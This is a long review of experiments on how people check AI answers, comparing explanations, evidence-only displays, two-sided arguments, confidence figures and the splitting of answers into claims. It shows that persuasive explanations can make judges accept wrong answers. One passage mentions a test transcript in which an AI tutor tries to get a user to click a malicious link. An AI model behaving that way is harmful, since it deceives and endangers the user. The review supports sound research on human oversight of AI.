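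The wording of an explanation can affect people as much as its content. *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) showed 68 people answers to factual questions with a step-by-step rationale. Some rationales contained a planted error, and some ended with a sentence expressing certainty or doubt. The rationale appeared either with the answer, after a short delay, or only when the participant clicked a button.

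People accepted 94% of answers with a correct rationale and 86% of those with a flawed one. They accepted 96% when the rationale ended with a sentence expressing confidence, 84% when it ended with one expressing doubt, and 91% when it had neither. Changing that sentence from confident to doubtful therefore lowered acceptance by 12 percentage points, more than the 8-point drop from an error in the reasoning. Timing made no significant difference, but each timing group had only 22 or 23 people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

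The 86% shows that people often overlook or forgive bad reasoning, but not how often they would accept a wrong answer because of it. In the example that Sun and colleagues give, the flawed rationale places Miami in California but still correctly concludes that the city is not on the West Coast, so a person who accepted that answer was right to do so. Every participant also had access to a rationale, so the experiment can't show whether having one helps.

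### When a prose explanation is worth showing

A prose explanation is worth showing when it gives the judge a check that is much easier than working out the answer and that a wrong answer would probably fail. Suppose an AI system recommends a dose for a child. If the explanation is "the leaflet allows 10 mg per kilogram and the child weighs 20 kilograms", a nurse can check it by looking up two facts and doing one multiplication. "This is a standard dose for a child of this age" sounds just as reasonable, but she would have to research the dose herself.

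The judge also needs a reason to check. When a missed error would be serious, it makes sense to have her commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, if she can form a useful opinion unaided and the organisation can accept somewhat worse results when the AI is right. Paying her for accuracy or telling her what depends on the decision may also help. If she has only a few seconds, the explanation should give only the fact to check and where to find it.

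An explanation that argues only for the recommended answer is risky when the judge can't quickly check that answer. Adding the best case against the answer may help judges accept fewer wrong answers, though showing both sides did not improve overall accuracy in the Bansal experiment. A tested confidence figure is shorter than an explanation and worked as well in that experiment. Designers should leave out phrases such as "I am certain" unless they have measured how often the system is right when it uses them.

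## Showing evidence with or without the AI's verdict

A system that explains its answer usually also gives a verdict on whether the answer or claim is right. Designers can leave out both the reasoning and the verdict. In this evidence-only display, the judge reads the search results, passages or quotations the system found and draws her own conclusion. Four experiments help to show what judges gain and lose from this display.

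In one of these studies, the AI's answers may be wrong. In the other three, people decide whether a claim is true with help from an AI system that may reach the wrong verdict. For those three, the researchers split their results by whether the AI's verdict was right, even for people who never saw it. This keeps the comparison fair, because claims the AI gets wrong are often harder for people too.

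### Reading the passages or ChatGPT's account of them

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowd workers to judge 20 claims each, half of them true. The claims' writers had used Wikipedia to make them as misleading as possible, and checking each claim required at least two sentences from Wikipedia.

One group saw only the claim. A second also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs, averaging 188 words each, that a search program had picked. A third saw the claim with a verdict and short explanation from ChatGPT, which had read the same ten paragraphs. A fourth saw both the paragraphs and the explanation. The last group saw a contrastive explanation, with one paragraph arguing that the claim is true and another arguing that it is false.

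| Shown with the claim | Accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation with verdict | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Contrastive explanation | 73% | 56% |

Across all claims, people were about equally accurate with explanations (74%) and with passages (73%), but they took 1.0 minute per claim with explanations and 2.5 with passages. When ChatGPT was wrong, however, people who read its explanations were significantly less accurate than people who saw only the claim. Many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they trusted it because they knew nothing about the subject.

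People who did reject a wrong explanation most often noticed that it contradicted itself (41% of cases). In one example, ChatGPT called a claim about the death and burial of Charles Evans Hughes false, then listed facts that supported it. The model was GPT-3.5, and such contradictions may be rarer in newer models.

The passages did no harm when ChatGPT was wrong, but they did not clearly help either. Each figure in the last column rests on only about 70 judgments, because each group had 16 people and the verdict was wrong 22% of the time. The search also limited the passages' usefulness, because the ten paragraphs it returned lacked some of the needed evidence for 18.5% of the claims. ChatGPT was wrong about those claims more often. By calculation, evidence was missing for about 27% of the claims it got wrong and 16% of those it got right. Showing the passages instead of the explanation therefore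 removes ChatGPT's reasoning, but the passages still come from the same search and can lack the same evidence.

People who saw the explanation alongside the passages took 2.7 minutes per claim, no less than with the passages alone. They may also have caught fewer errors (43% against 54%), though the difference could be due to chance. When they overruled a wrong explanation, it was mostly because of something in the passages.

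### Asking the AI to argue both sides

Contrastive explanations are a kind of one-turn debate. Compared with a one-sided explanation, they raised accuracy from 35% to 56% when ChatGPT's verdict was wrong and lowered it from 87% to 73% when the verdict was right. Both changes were significant. Contrastive explanations were no better than passages in either case.

Si and colleagues asked people how they had decided. In about 42% of the replies, people said that one side argued better, which is a poor test when a model can write a good argument for anything. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third among baseball managers for career wins. He was fifth. The paragraph against the claim gave the correct rank, but the paragraph in favour repeated "third" and credited Wikipedia. A judge without the passages could not tell which paragraph to believe.

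In another 27% of replies, people said that both paragraphs supported the same answer. Sometimes, when asked to explain why a true claim was false, ChatGPT had said it was true instead. This helped the judges, but a model that argues any side on request would not help them in this way.

The debates over hidden stories gave judges verified quotes from both sides, and often rebuttals. Without such quotes and rebuttals, a second argument seems mainly to make people doubt the first, whether or not the first is right.

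### Similar accuracy, very different errors

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) studied how people check facts that an AI system has extracted from documents, as researchers do when they build a dataset from published papers. The 162 participants each checked 15 answers about three news articles on threatened animals. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. A language model had deliberately written the wrong answers to be plausible, and a researcher had matched their style to the style of the correct ones. For example, one article reported that feeding predators had cut attacks on the nests of a Scottish bird from 53% to 22%. The wrong answer gave a 35% rise in breeding success instead.

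One group could open the full article. A second saw the three paragraphs that best matched the words of the answer. The third saw an explanation from a language model that had read the article. The researchers told this group that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had actually asked the model to justify the answer.

The first three columns of figures below come from Irons and colleagues. The last two are calculated from accuracy and acceptance, using the earlier formula for recovering detection.

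| Support | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Seconds per answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 85.7% | 71.5% | 45.8 | 74% | 91% |
| Three passages | 83.1% | 64.7% | 33.0 | 81% | 84% |
| Explanation | 80.8% | 86.5% | 25.4 | 40% | 98% |

People who read explanations missed about 60% of the errors. In the paper's test on the wrong answers, they caught significantly fewer than either of the other groups. Overall accuracy and time alone would have hidden this problem, because the differences in accuracy were not significant and explanations saved the most time. For correct judgments, the only ones timed, explanations cut the time per answer by 45%, compared with 28% for the passages.

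Readers of explanations trusted the AI that had produced the answers more than the other groups did. They rated it 5.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 for people with the article and 4.3 for people with passages. They were just as confident in their judgments as everyone else, and they trusted the explanations no more than the other groups trusted the article or the passages.

Even the 40% may be an overestimate. For some wrong answers, the model did not follow its instructions and explained why the answer was incorrect, and the researchers left these explanations in. People presumably caught many of those errors just by reading the explanations.

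The explanations seem to have made people more lenient but only slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. If judges' impressions of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, the curves are about 2.0 standard deviations apart with the full article, 1.9 with passages and 1.8 with explanations. Warning judges to be stricter might then help them catch some of the wrong answers they missed with explanations. But this estimate combines explanations that defended wrong answers with explanations that exposed them, and the ones that defended wrong answers may have made them far harder to tell from right ones.

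Passages, by contrast, made people strict. The search program looked for paragraphs that shared words with the answer. For the wrong answer "Alberta, Canada", it would find nothing relevant in an article about Scotland, and the reader could take that as a reason to reject the answer. Readers can also reject a right answer this way if the program misses the paragraph that supports it. At the rates in the table, if 100 of 1,000 answers were wrong, people with passages would miss 19 errors and reject 143 right answers, while people with the full article would miss 26 errors and reject 82 right answers.

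Checking some answers takes more than three paragraphs of the article. The researchers compared answers that gave a single fact, such as the location of a study, with synthesized answers, which listed or summarised material from across the article. For single facts, the type of support made no difference to accuracy. For synthesized answers, people were significantly more accurate with the full article than with an explanation. They also seemed more accurate with the article than with passages, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.08). The explanation made people more likely to accept answers, mostly synthesized ones. The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory, but it makes sense, since a list of threats to a species may draw on the whole article, unlike a location, which one paragraph can settle.

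All these figures describe people who looked at the support. The researchers excluded an article from a participant's results if the participant hadn't opened the PDF, or had opened the passages or explanations for fewer than four of the five answers. Detection would probably be lower with any of the three kinds of support in ordinary use, where many people never click on a link.

### Taking a fact-checking assistant apart

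Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind built an assistant whose output they could show in pieces. It splits a sentence into factual claims and searches the web for evidence on each. It then selects quotes, which a program checks word for word against the search results. It explains how the evidence bears on each claim, then gives a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence. The researchers tested it on 1,918 sentences that the chatbot Gemini had written for real users, and took the majority view of three trained fact-checkers as the truth.

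The researchers ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted runs, which left about 33. They took the most common verdict as the assistant's answer and the percentage of runs with that verdict as its confidence. For example, if 20 of 33 runs produced the verdict "accurate", the assistant's confidence in that answer was 61%.

The assistant was right about 87.7% of the sentences, while crowd workers without help averaged 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of the unaided workers. So the researchers used the assistant's verdicts for the other 1,638 sentences and gave these 280 to people. They then asked which parts of the assistant's output would help people judge them.

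Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, rated these sentences and some slightly easier ones. All could do their own research online. One group had no assistance, another saw only search results, and another saw search results with the selected quotes. Six groups each saw a different combination that included the assistant's reasoning, verdicts or confidence. The last group saw two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts, as in a one-turn debate.

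The table gives individual accuracy on the 280 sentences for five of the groups. The 45% figure is calculated from the other figures in its row and the assistant's own accuracy.

| Display | All 280 sentences | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
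| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two opposing cases | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

The evidence-only display, which showed search results with quotes, made people more accurate where the assistant was right. Where it was wrong, their accuracy rose from 61.5% to 64.0%, a difference well within chance. When the display also included the assistant's reasoning and verdict, accuracy where the assistant was right reached 84% with its confidence shown and 86% without it. But both groups did significantly worse than unaided people where the assistant was wrong, so the gains and losses largely cancelled out.

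People may have ignored the two opposing cases, which contained twice as much text as the next longest display. The researchers also hadn't trained the assistant to argue for both sides.

The evidence in the evidence-only display was not neutral, because it came from a run that had reached the assistant's majority verdict. When that verdict was wrong, people read quotes that had led the assistant to a wrong conclusion, yet they still did no worse than unaided people. This result is reassuring, but it comes from an assistant that was not trying to mislead anyone.

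### How firm the result is

The overall benefit of the evidence-only display has a p-value of 0.023, and the researchers report no correction for comparing nine displays with the unaided group. If none of the nine had any effect, at least one would still have roughly a 19% chance of producing a p-value this low, assuming the comparisons are independent. The harm from showing evidence, reasoning and verdicts together is better established (p < 0.001) and would survive a correction. The experiment therefore provides stronger evidence against showing the full output on doubtful cases than for showing evidence alone.

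It is less clear which part of the full output lowers accuracy. People who saw only a verdict with a confidence figure also did significantly worse where the assistant was wrong (p = 0.042), even though the confidence figures for these sentences were low and the instructions explained what they meant. The drops in accuracy from displays with a verdict alone, or with reasoning but no verdict, were not significant, though at least one came close.

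Higher pay did not stop raters from over-relying on the assistant. In another test, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. Unaided raters became more accurate on the sentences the assistant got wrong (67.1%, up from 61.4%), but raters who saw its reasoning and verdicts still did much worse than unaided raters. In the maze experiments, a larger bonus did reduce over-reliance. The difference may be that checking the assistant's reasoning takes far more work than following a drawn path.

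People also took longer with every display than without assistance, and longest with search results alone. Passages saved time in the experiment by Irons and colleagues because the alternative was reading a whole article. But an unaided rater judging one chatbot sentence can stop searching whenever she likes, so extra material gives her more to read.

### What happened as the raters improved

Jain and colleagues then collected more ratings with the evidence-only display and took a majority vote on each of the 280 sentences. The vote was right on 84.5% of them. Combining these votes with the assistant's own verdicts on the rest achieved complementarity, with 91.3% accuracy over all 1,918 sentences. The assistant alone had reached 87.7%, and the same division of labour with unaided raters had reached 89.3%.

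Some of the last two points may come from practice rather than the evidence, as the researchers acknowledge. The unaided votes came from the first round of the study, while the votes with evidence came from a later round that was open to earlier participants, so many of those raters had already practised. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the result, which probably inflates the result slightly.

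A third wave suggests that practice mattered a lot. Unaided raters in that wave were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first, and on 74.1% of the 280 difficult ones. Some raters had also gained experience from other teams' fact-checking tasks. The table compares the combined system with and without each display, using majority votes for the 280 difficult sentences.

| Third wave | Combined accuracy |
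|---|---|
| Practised raters, no assistance | 90.3% |
| Practised raters, evidence only | 90.5% |
| Practised raters, full output with confidence | 88.9% |

The evidence-only display no longer helped, and the full output now lowered individual accuracy across the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = 0.004). One plausible reason is that practised raters could find good evidence themselves, so the quotes added little, while a wrong verdict could still lead them to abandon a correct judgment. Weaker raters may also have dropped out between waves, which would produce the same pattern even if no one had learned much.

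A display that helps new reviewers may therefore need to be tested again a few months later. The easiest way to do this is to keep having reviewers judge a small share of cases without assistance.

### Evidence beside a verdict

The fourth experiment is more favourable to explanations. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 people eight claims from professional fact-checking websites. Everyone saw an AI system's verdict, its certainty as a percentage, and two boxes that opened evidence documents in the same window. One group got no explanation, another read an explanation of the verdict, and a third read an explanation of why the system was more or less certain. The AI was wrong about half the claims.

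People could either use the AI's prediction or choose to do more research.

| Explanation | Used a right prediction | Used a wrong prediction | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 36% | 83% |
| Of the verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% |
| Of the certainty | 71% | 32% | 55% |

The type of explanation made no significant difference to how often people used the AI's predictions, whether these were right or wrong. But with either explanation, the share of people who opened both documents for every claim fell from 83% to about 56%. The explanations quoted or summarised the evidence, and some participants said they could spot the AI's errors by comparing the explanation with the evidence. Others may have accepted the summary in place of the document. That would be risky if the system quoted selectively, a danger Warren and colleagues raise.

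This result conflicts with the other three less than it appears to. Everyone saw the verdict, so the experiment measures what an explanation adds to a verdict with evidence and can't show the effect of removing the verdict. Si and colleagues made the closest comparison, between passages alone and passages with an explanation. They also found no significant difference, although the group with passages alone did not see a verdict.

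The response options matter too. A person who isn't sure can choose "more research" without saying the AI is wrong, and people did so for more than a quarter of the correct predictions. In the other experiments, an unsure judge usually had to decide, and the easiest choice was to accept the AI's verdict.

The researchers originally asked people whether each claim was true and set no time limit. In early sessions, participants concentrated on the evidence and often ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question and limited people to five minutes per claim. Those sessions involved only three people, all thinking aloud, but they suggest that when the evidence is short and easy to reach, some judges will work from it without being told to.

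Easy access probably explains why so many people opened the evidence. All but 3 of the 208 participants opened some, whereas most people in the earlier experiment with web links never followed one. Warren and colleagues think it helped that people could stay on the page, and that fact-checking may have seemed more serious than answering trivia questions.

The results may also depend on the particular claims used, since there were only eight and the AI misjudged four of them. As is usual, people who saw an explanation of the verdict used slightly more of the AI's predictions, both right and wrong, than people who saw no explanation.

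The certainty figures swayed people even though they were useless as a guide to whether a prediction was right. The researchers chose the claims so that high certainty was as common among wrong predictions as among right ones, yet people used 63% of the high-certainty predictions and 47% of the low-certainty ones. The confidence figures in the Bansal experiment, by contrast, matched the AI's real accuracy.

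Participants also complained that the evidence boxes did not name their sources. The researchers had removed the names to avoid bias and told people to treat all the evidence as reasonably reliable. Without names, some people judged the documents by their style and gave more credit to those with statistics. Naming the sources would give people a better basis for judging the documents.

### How accurate the AI must be before its verdict helps

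In the three experiments with an evidence-only display, people did better when the AI was right if they saw its reasoning and verdict, or an explanation defending its answer, and better when it was wrong if they saw only the evidence. Which display leads to more correct judgments therefore depends on how often the AI is right. The break-even points below are calculated from each experiment's results and assume that people would behave the same way at other error rates.

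| | Points gained by adding the explanation when the AI is right | Points lost when it is wrong | Share of right AI outputs at which the displays tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | 8 | 19 | 70% |
| Irons and colleagues | 14 | 40 | 74% |
| Jain and colleagues | 7 | 19 | 74% |

The three figures are surprisingly close for such different tasks. Many systems are right more often than this, so a designer who cares only about accuracy would often show the explanation. In Google DeepMind's third wave, too, some of the fuller displays did better than evidence alone on sentences where the assistant was more confident.

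Suppose an AI system is right 90% of the time. Over 1,000 outputs, showing the evidence without the verdict would help people avoid 19 to 40 of the AI's 100 errors, but they would misjudge 60 to 125 more of the cases it got right. The evidence-only display is therefore better if accepting a wrong answer does more than three or four times as much harm as doubting a right one. That could easily be true of a drug dose but probably not of a film recommendation.

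Si and colleagues suggested showing the explanation when the AI is probably right and the passages when it is probably wrong. Jain and colleagues tried a version of this that varied the display with the level of confidence, but it was no more accurate than using one display for all the cases they gave to people. On the sentences where the assistant's reasoning was reliable enough to help, the assistant was usually more accurate than the people it was helping.

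Leaving those sentences to the assistant also lets errors through. At 91.3% accuracy, about 168 of the 1,918 sentences still had the wrong label. By calculation, about 125 of these were among the sentences the assistant decided alone, where no choice of display could have helped because no person checked them.

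## Splitting an answer into claims or short steps

A long answer can contain twenty true statements and one false one. A judge who must accept or reject the whole text may miss the false statement, or may reject the text without being able to say what is wrong with it. Developers therefore often have a program split the answer into atomic claims, which a person or another program checks one at a time. Each check is easier than judging the whole answer, but there are many checks, and someone has to combine the results into a single verdict.

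### From an answer to a list of claims

The procedure has five steps. A language model extracts the claims and then rewrites each one so that it makes sense on its own. A search program finds evidence on each claim, a judge compares the claim with that evidence, and a rule combines the judgments.

Suppose a man of 70 who takes a blood thinner asks whether he can use Dolexin, an invented painkiller, for his back. An AI system replies:

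> Yes, doctors prescribe Dolexin to adults with back pain. In a trial with 400 patients, it relieved pain better than paracetamol at every age. The usual dose is one tablet twice a day.

The drug's leaflet confirms the use and the dose. It also reports that Dolexin beat paracetamol over the whole trial but did no better in patients over 65, and it tells people on blood thinners not to take the drug. A model might extract these claims from the answer:

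> 1. Doctors prescribe Dolexin to adults with back pain.
> 2. The trial had 400 patients.
> 3. It relieved pain better than paracetamol.
> 4. The usual dose is one tablet twice a day.

Claim 3 has lost the words "at every age". The leaflet supports the shortened claim, so a judge would accept it, even though the answer's original sentence is false. With its context restored, the claim becomes "In a trial with 400 patients, Dolexin relieved pain better than paracetamol at every age", and the same judge would reject it. Dropping a qualifier can also make a correct answer look wrong, for example when "most adults" becomes "adults".

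Suppose the system had described the trial correctly. All the claims would be true, and a judge checking them one by one would accept them all. The answer would still be dangerous because it leaves out the warning about blood thinners. The extraction also dropped the word "Yes", which answered the man's question. Adding the claim "A man of 70 who takes a blood thinner can use Dolexin" would give the judge a reason to look for warnings.

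Faulty splits also occur in practice. *VetScore* (2026), which describes a system that checks long answers about animal health, examined 120 randomly chosen segments and found problems in 11. The most common problem, a slight change of meaning, occurred in five. It found nothing missing from the lists, and correcting the faulty splits barely changed the final scores. But a check like this compares the list with the answer, so it can't find a warning that the answer left out.

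### How much context each claim needs

*Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) discusses the sentence "She was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986" in a text about the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson. Replacing "she" with "Ann Jansson" is not enough, because a page about someone else with that name could seem to confirm the claim. Adding "the Swedish footballer" prevents this. Adding her birth date and club as well could lead the judge to reject a true claim for lack of a source that also confirms those details.

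A molecular fact, in their terms, has just enough context to identify what it is about. To measure the harm from adding too much, they had GPT-4 add context to 812 claims from ChatGPT's answers, then generated articles that supported the original claim but not the added detail. An automatic checker switched from accepting to rejecting 13.4% of the claims when GPT-4 had a simple instruction to add context, and 3.9% when it had a stricter one. After reading these cases, the researchers attributed 72.5% of them to excess context under the simple instruction and 43.8% under the stricter one, or about 10% and 2% of all the claims. They give the average as 6%. At that rate, an answer with 15 claims would have about a 60% chance of containing at least one such error, if the errors are independent.

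Claims have no standard size. Gunjal and Durrett cite a comparison in which one method extracted an average of 20.2 claims per biography and another extracted 32.9. The difference matters when someone combines the judgments of individual claims.

### Ten small checks and one verdict

The obvious rule is to reject an answer if the judge rejects any of its claims. If she wrongly rejects 5% of true claims and her mistakes are independent, she will reject 40% of entirely correct answers that contain ten claims (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). Splitting the same text into 20 claims would raise this to 64%, and into 33 claims to 82%. To reject only 5% of correct ten-claim answers, she could wrongly reject only about 0.5% of true claims.

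Her mistakes will often be related. If a failed search makes her doubt everything in one answer, her false alarms fall on fewer answers, and she could reject as few as 5% of right answers. If no two false alarms fell on the same answer, she would reject 50%.

A tolerance rule reduces false alarms by accepting answers with only one rejected claim. Another option is to send each rejected claim to a second judge and reject the answer only if both judges reject the same claim. The table gives the share of ten-claim answers that each rule rejects, assuming that judges reject 80% of false claims and 5% of true ones and that all mistakes are independent.

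| Reject the answer if | All claims true | One false claim | Three false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge rejects any claim | 40% | 87% | 99% |
| The judge rejects at least two claims | 9% | 31% | 93% |
| Two judges reject the same claim | 2% | 65% | 95% |

The tolerance rule still catches answers with several errors, but it accepts most answers with only one. That error could be in the dose, and a persuasive wrong answer may need only one false claim. A percentage rule, such as rejecting an answer when more than 10% of its claims fail, also lets a system add true but trivial claims until one false claim is no longer enough to reject the answer.

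The second check does better on both right answers and answers with one error. It also adds little work, since the second judge checks an average of only half a claim for a right answer with ten claims. The figures overstate the benefit, though, because a misleading passage that fools one judge may well fool another.

Automatic checkers often give each claim a score from 0 to 1 instead of a verdict. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, combine these scores with the harmonic mean, which gives low scores extra weight, and accept the text if the result is above 0.5. They avoid using the lowest score because one mistake by the checker could then cause a correct answer to be rejected. But their rule can also accept a text when the checker rates one of its claims as probably false. If nine claims score 0.95 and the tenth scores 0.2, the harmonic mean is 0.69 and the text passes.

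### Errors that a list exposes and errors that it hides

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) measures how accurate a model's writing is by splitting it into atomic claims. A text's score is the share of its claims that a trusted source supports. People checked biographies by three AI systems against Wikipedia. The biographies contained 26 to 41 claims on average and cost about $4 each to check. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and the search-based PerplexityAI 71.5%. The systems date from early 2023, but later researchers have kept using the method.

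In ChatGPT's biographies, 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims, so a judge who had to accept or reject whole sentences would often have been partly wrong. Splitting helps most when one line of the source contradicts one claim. For example, PerplexityAI wrote that the baseball player Eric Hacker was the International League's Pitcher of the Year, while Wikipedia lists him as Pitcher of the Week. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims and found a single contradicting sentence for 43% of them. For another 23%, the judge had to read the whole page to see that it never mentioned the claim.

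FActScore does not measure what a text leaves out. One biography of Mary I of England in the paper explains how she lost her place in the line of succession but not how she regained it and became queen. Its claims are accurate, but a reader would miss the main point. FActScore also weights every claim equally, as does *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method.

Min and colleagues also built programs that estimate the score without human checkers. The best estimates came within two percentage points of the human scores. But a program can get the average right while misjudging many individual claims, if it wrongly accepts about as many as it wrongly rejects. Those mistakes matter more than the average to someone deciding whether to trust a particular answer. ChatGPT judged individual claims better than a smaller model did, and when it was wrong, it mostly accepted claims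 that Wikipedia did not support.

A false connection between true claims is even harder to see in a list. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives the example of Amy, who leaves her violent partner and later goes out with another man. A summary that puts the outing before the violence suggests that Amy provoked it, although each event happened.

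The researchers made 1,303 sets of such summaries from books and television scripts by having a model retell the events in the wrong order. They then measured how often a checker scored the true summary above a reordered one. Guessing would achieve 50%. FActScore's method, run with OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini, achieved 50.5%, while the same model achieved 64.2% when it read each summary whole. Splitting therefore removed almost all of the model's limited ability to detect the reordering, though reading the whole text was not very reliable either. Zheng and colleagues built a method that also checks the order of events, and it beat the other claim-by-claim methods by more than 8%. A list of claims can expose a false sequence if it includes the order as a separate claim, such as "Mike was violent after Amy went out with John".

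### When splitting helps an automatic checker

Hu and colleagues tested several extraction methods with automatic checkers of different strength. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the rate of accepting right answers. FActScore's method extracts as many small claims as it can, while VeriScore extracts fewer, keeping only those that a search could verify.

| Text and checker | Not split | FActScore's method | VeriScore |
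|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims, AlignScore | 54.8% | 56.9% | 52.2% |
| Wikipedia claims, MiniCheck | 80.0% | 71.1% | 74.7% |
| ChatGPT answers, MiniCheck | 56.8% | 56.3% | 59.0% |
| ChatGPT answers, GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 57.9% | 67.3% |

Extracting the smallest claims slightly improved the performance of AlignScore, the weakest checker, but lowered the stronger checkers' scores by 9 points on short Wikipedia claims and 7 points on ChatGPT's longer answers.

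Hu and colleagues explain the pattern as a trade-off. Let W be the checker's accuracy on the whole text and P its accuracy on the smaller claims. One search misleads the checker with probability e. Splitting requires several searches and can distort the claims, so its total chance of introducing an error, E, is higher. Splitting helps when

P(1 − E) > W(1 − e)

If e is 5% and E is 12%, splitting takes a weak checker that scores 60% on whole texts and 75% on small claims from 57% to 66% overall. A strong checker that scores 85% on whole texts and 90% on small claims drops from 81% to 79%. The formula is only a rough guide, because Hu and colleagues did not measure either error rate.

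Much of the lost accuracy seems to come from bad splits. The researchers had a model look for errors in the list of claims and revise it. For ChatGPT's answers split with FActScore's method, this raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly above its accuracy without splitting. With VeriScore, accuracy rose by only one point, to 68.3%.

To find the best claim size, they also tested texts of one to nine sentences, each split into a fixed number of claims. For single sentences, F1 (a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall) fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine claims. For nine-sentence texts, it rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six claims, then fell back to 0.62 with nine. The best number of claims never exceeded the number of sentences, so for these checkers a claim should usually be at least as long as a sentence, much larger than the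 single facts that FActScore extracts. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) also reports that the best size depends on the checker.

Newer studies suggest that matching evidence to claims matters as much as the size of the claims. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting raised F1 by 0.06 on one dataset when each claim came with its own evidence. When every claim came with the same evidence, splitting made almost no difference on that dataset and lowered F1 by 0.07 on another. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting numerical claims into yes-or-no questions made a model less accurate, because some questions led it away from the central fact.

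Leaving a complex claim whole can cause mistakes too. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes how strong evidence for two parts of a claim can outweigh evidence against the third, and *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports the same kind of mistake among claims that a model failed to split. Stronger models may need splitting less. In *MiniCheck* (2024), it barely changed GPT-4's accuracy and made checking two to four times as expensive. With a strong checker, the main reason to split an answer may be to find which part is wrong.

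### People working on parts of a question

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) provides the fullest evidence from human participants. Its questions covered facts, long stories, science, logic and whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each question 20 times, and the researchers took its most common answer. They then tested two kinds of help on 122 questions where the model had little confidence. The model's most common answer was right on 46 and wrong on 76.

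With top-two assistance, people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. With subtask assistance, the model divided the question into steps, almost nine on average, and answered each one. It asked a person about the roughly one in five steps where its confidence was below 80%, then combined all the step answers into a final answer.

| Help | AI right | AI wrong | All 122 questions |
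|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 19.3% | 28.4% |
| Top two answers | 60.9% | 24.6% | 38.3% |
| Subtasks | 35.8% | 20.5% | 26.3% |

Top-two help raised accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right (p = 0.006). The 5.3-point rise when it was wrong could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). Subtask help did not differ significantly from no help in either case, and its accuracy was 25.1 points lower than that of top-two help when the AI was right (p < 0.001).

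Xu and colleagues interpret the top-two results as over-reliance because people adopted a suggestion 61% of the time when the model's main answer was wrong. People were still right in 22% of those cases, presumably because the other suggestion was sometimes correct. Jain and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which this is not over-reliance because people did no worse than without help. But people were right only 19% of the time on their own, so they had little accuracy to lose. A wrong suggestion could lower accuracy more on questions that people usually get right.

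The subtask results depend heavily on one kind of question. Of the 122 questions, 17 were about whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. In one transcript, an AI tutor discusses gardening while trying to get the user to click a malicious link. The model turned this into ten subtasks about weeds, ground cover and cats, none of which covered the tutor's behaviour. The subtask system got all 17 questions wrong, while a majority vote of unaided people got 9 right. Guessing yes or no would get about half of them right, so the system's final answers probably never addressed the question.

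Without those 17 questions, accuracy would be about 25% with no help, 33% with the top two answers and 31% with subtasks, calculated from the individual results. This comparison makes the method look better than it is, because it excludes the worst failures after the fact. But it suggests that subtasks can help when the model generates the right questions.

Subtasks seemed to work best on questions that require several separate facts, such as finding a politician who took up a post in the year of two other events. The subtask system got 11 of 20 search questions right, compared with 9 for unaided people and 6 for the AI alone. On graduate-level science questions, most of which required weighing several technical constraints together, it got 1 of 12 right, while unaided people got 6. On long stories it got 10 of 16 right and unaided people got 6, but people answered almost none of the steps,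 and the AI alone also got 10. These results are majority votes on few questions, so they are only weak evidence of which tasks suit the method.

The experiment is also an indirect test of claim lists, because it split questions into steps rather than finished answers into claims, and the model produced the final answer. Xu and colleagues suggest that subtasks reduced reliance on the AI because people did not see its answers, but the interface they describe showed the AI's proposed answer to each step.

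Neither method made people and the AI together much more accurate than the AI alone. On 952 test questions, the best combinations reached 69.3% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone. In these combinations, the AI answered nearly all the questions and people handled only some doubtful ones. Xu and colleagues estimate that their study had only about a 5% chance of detecting a difference that small.

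### Highlighting claims inside the answer

Some interfaces leave the text whole and mark individual claims or facts within it. *HoT* (2025) tested this on arithmetic and reading questions, with a language model highlighting facts in the question and the places in its reasoning that used them. People who saw the highlights checked answers faster and recognised right answers more often than people who didn't, but the highlights also tended to make them believe wrong answers. A highlight shows only that a step uses a fact from the question, and many steps in a bad argument do that too. The symbolic references in basketball summaries also saved time but did not help people find errors.

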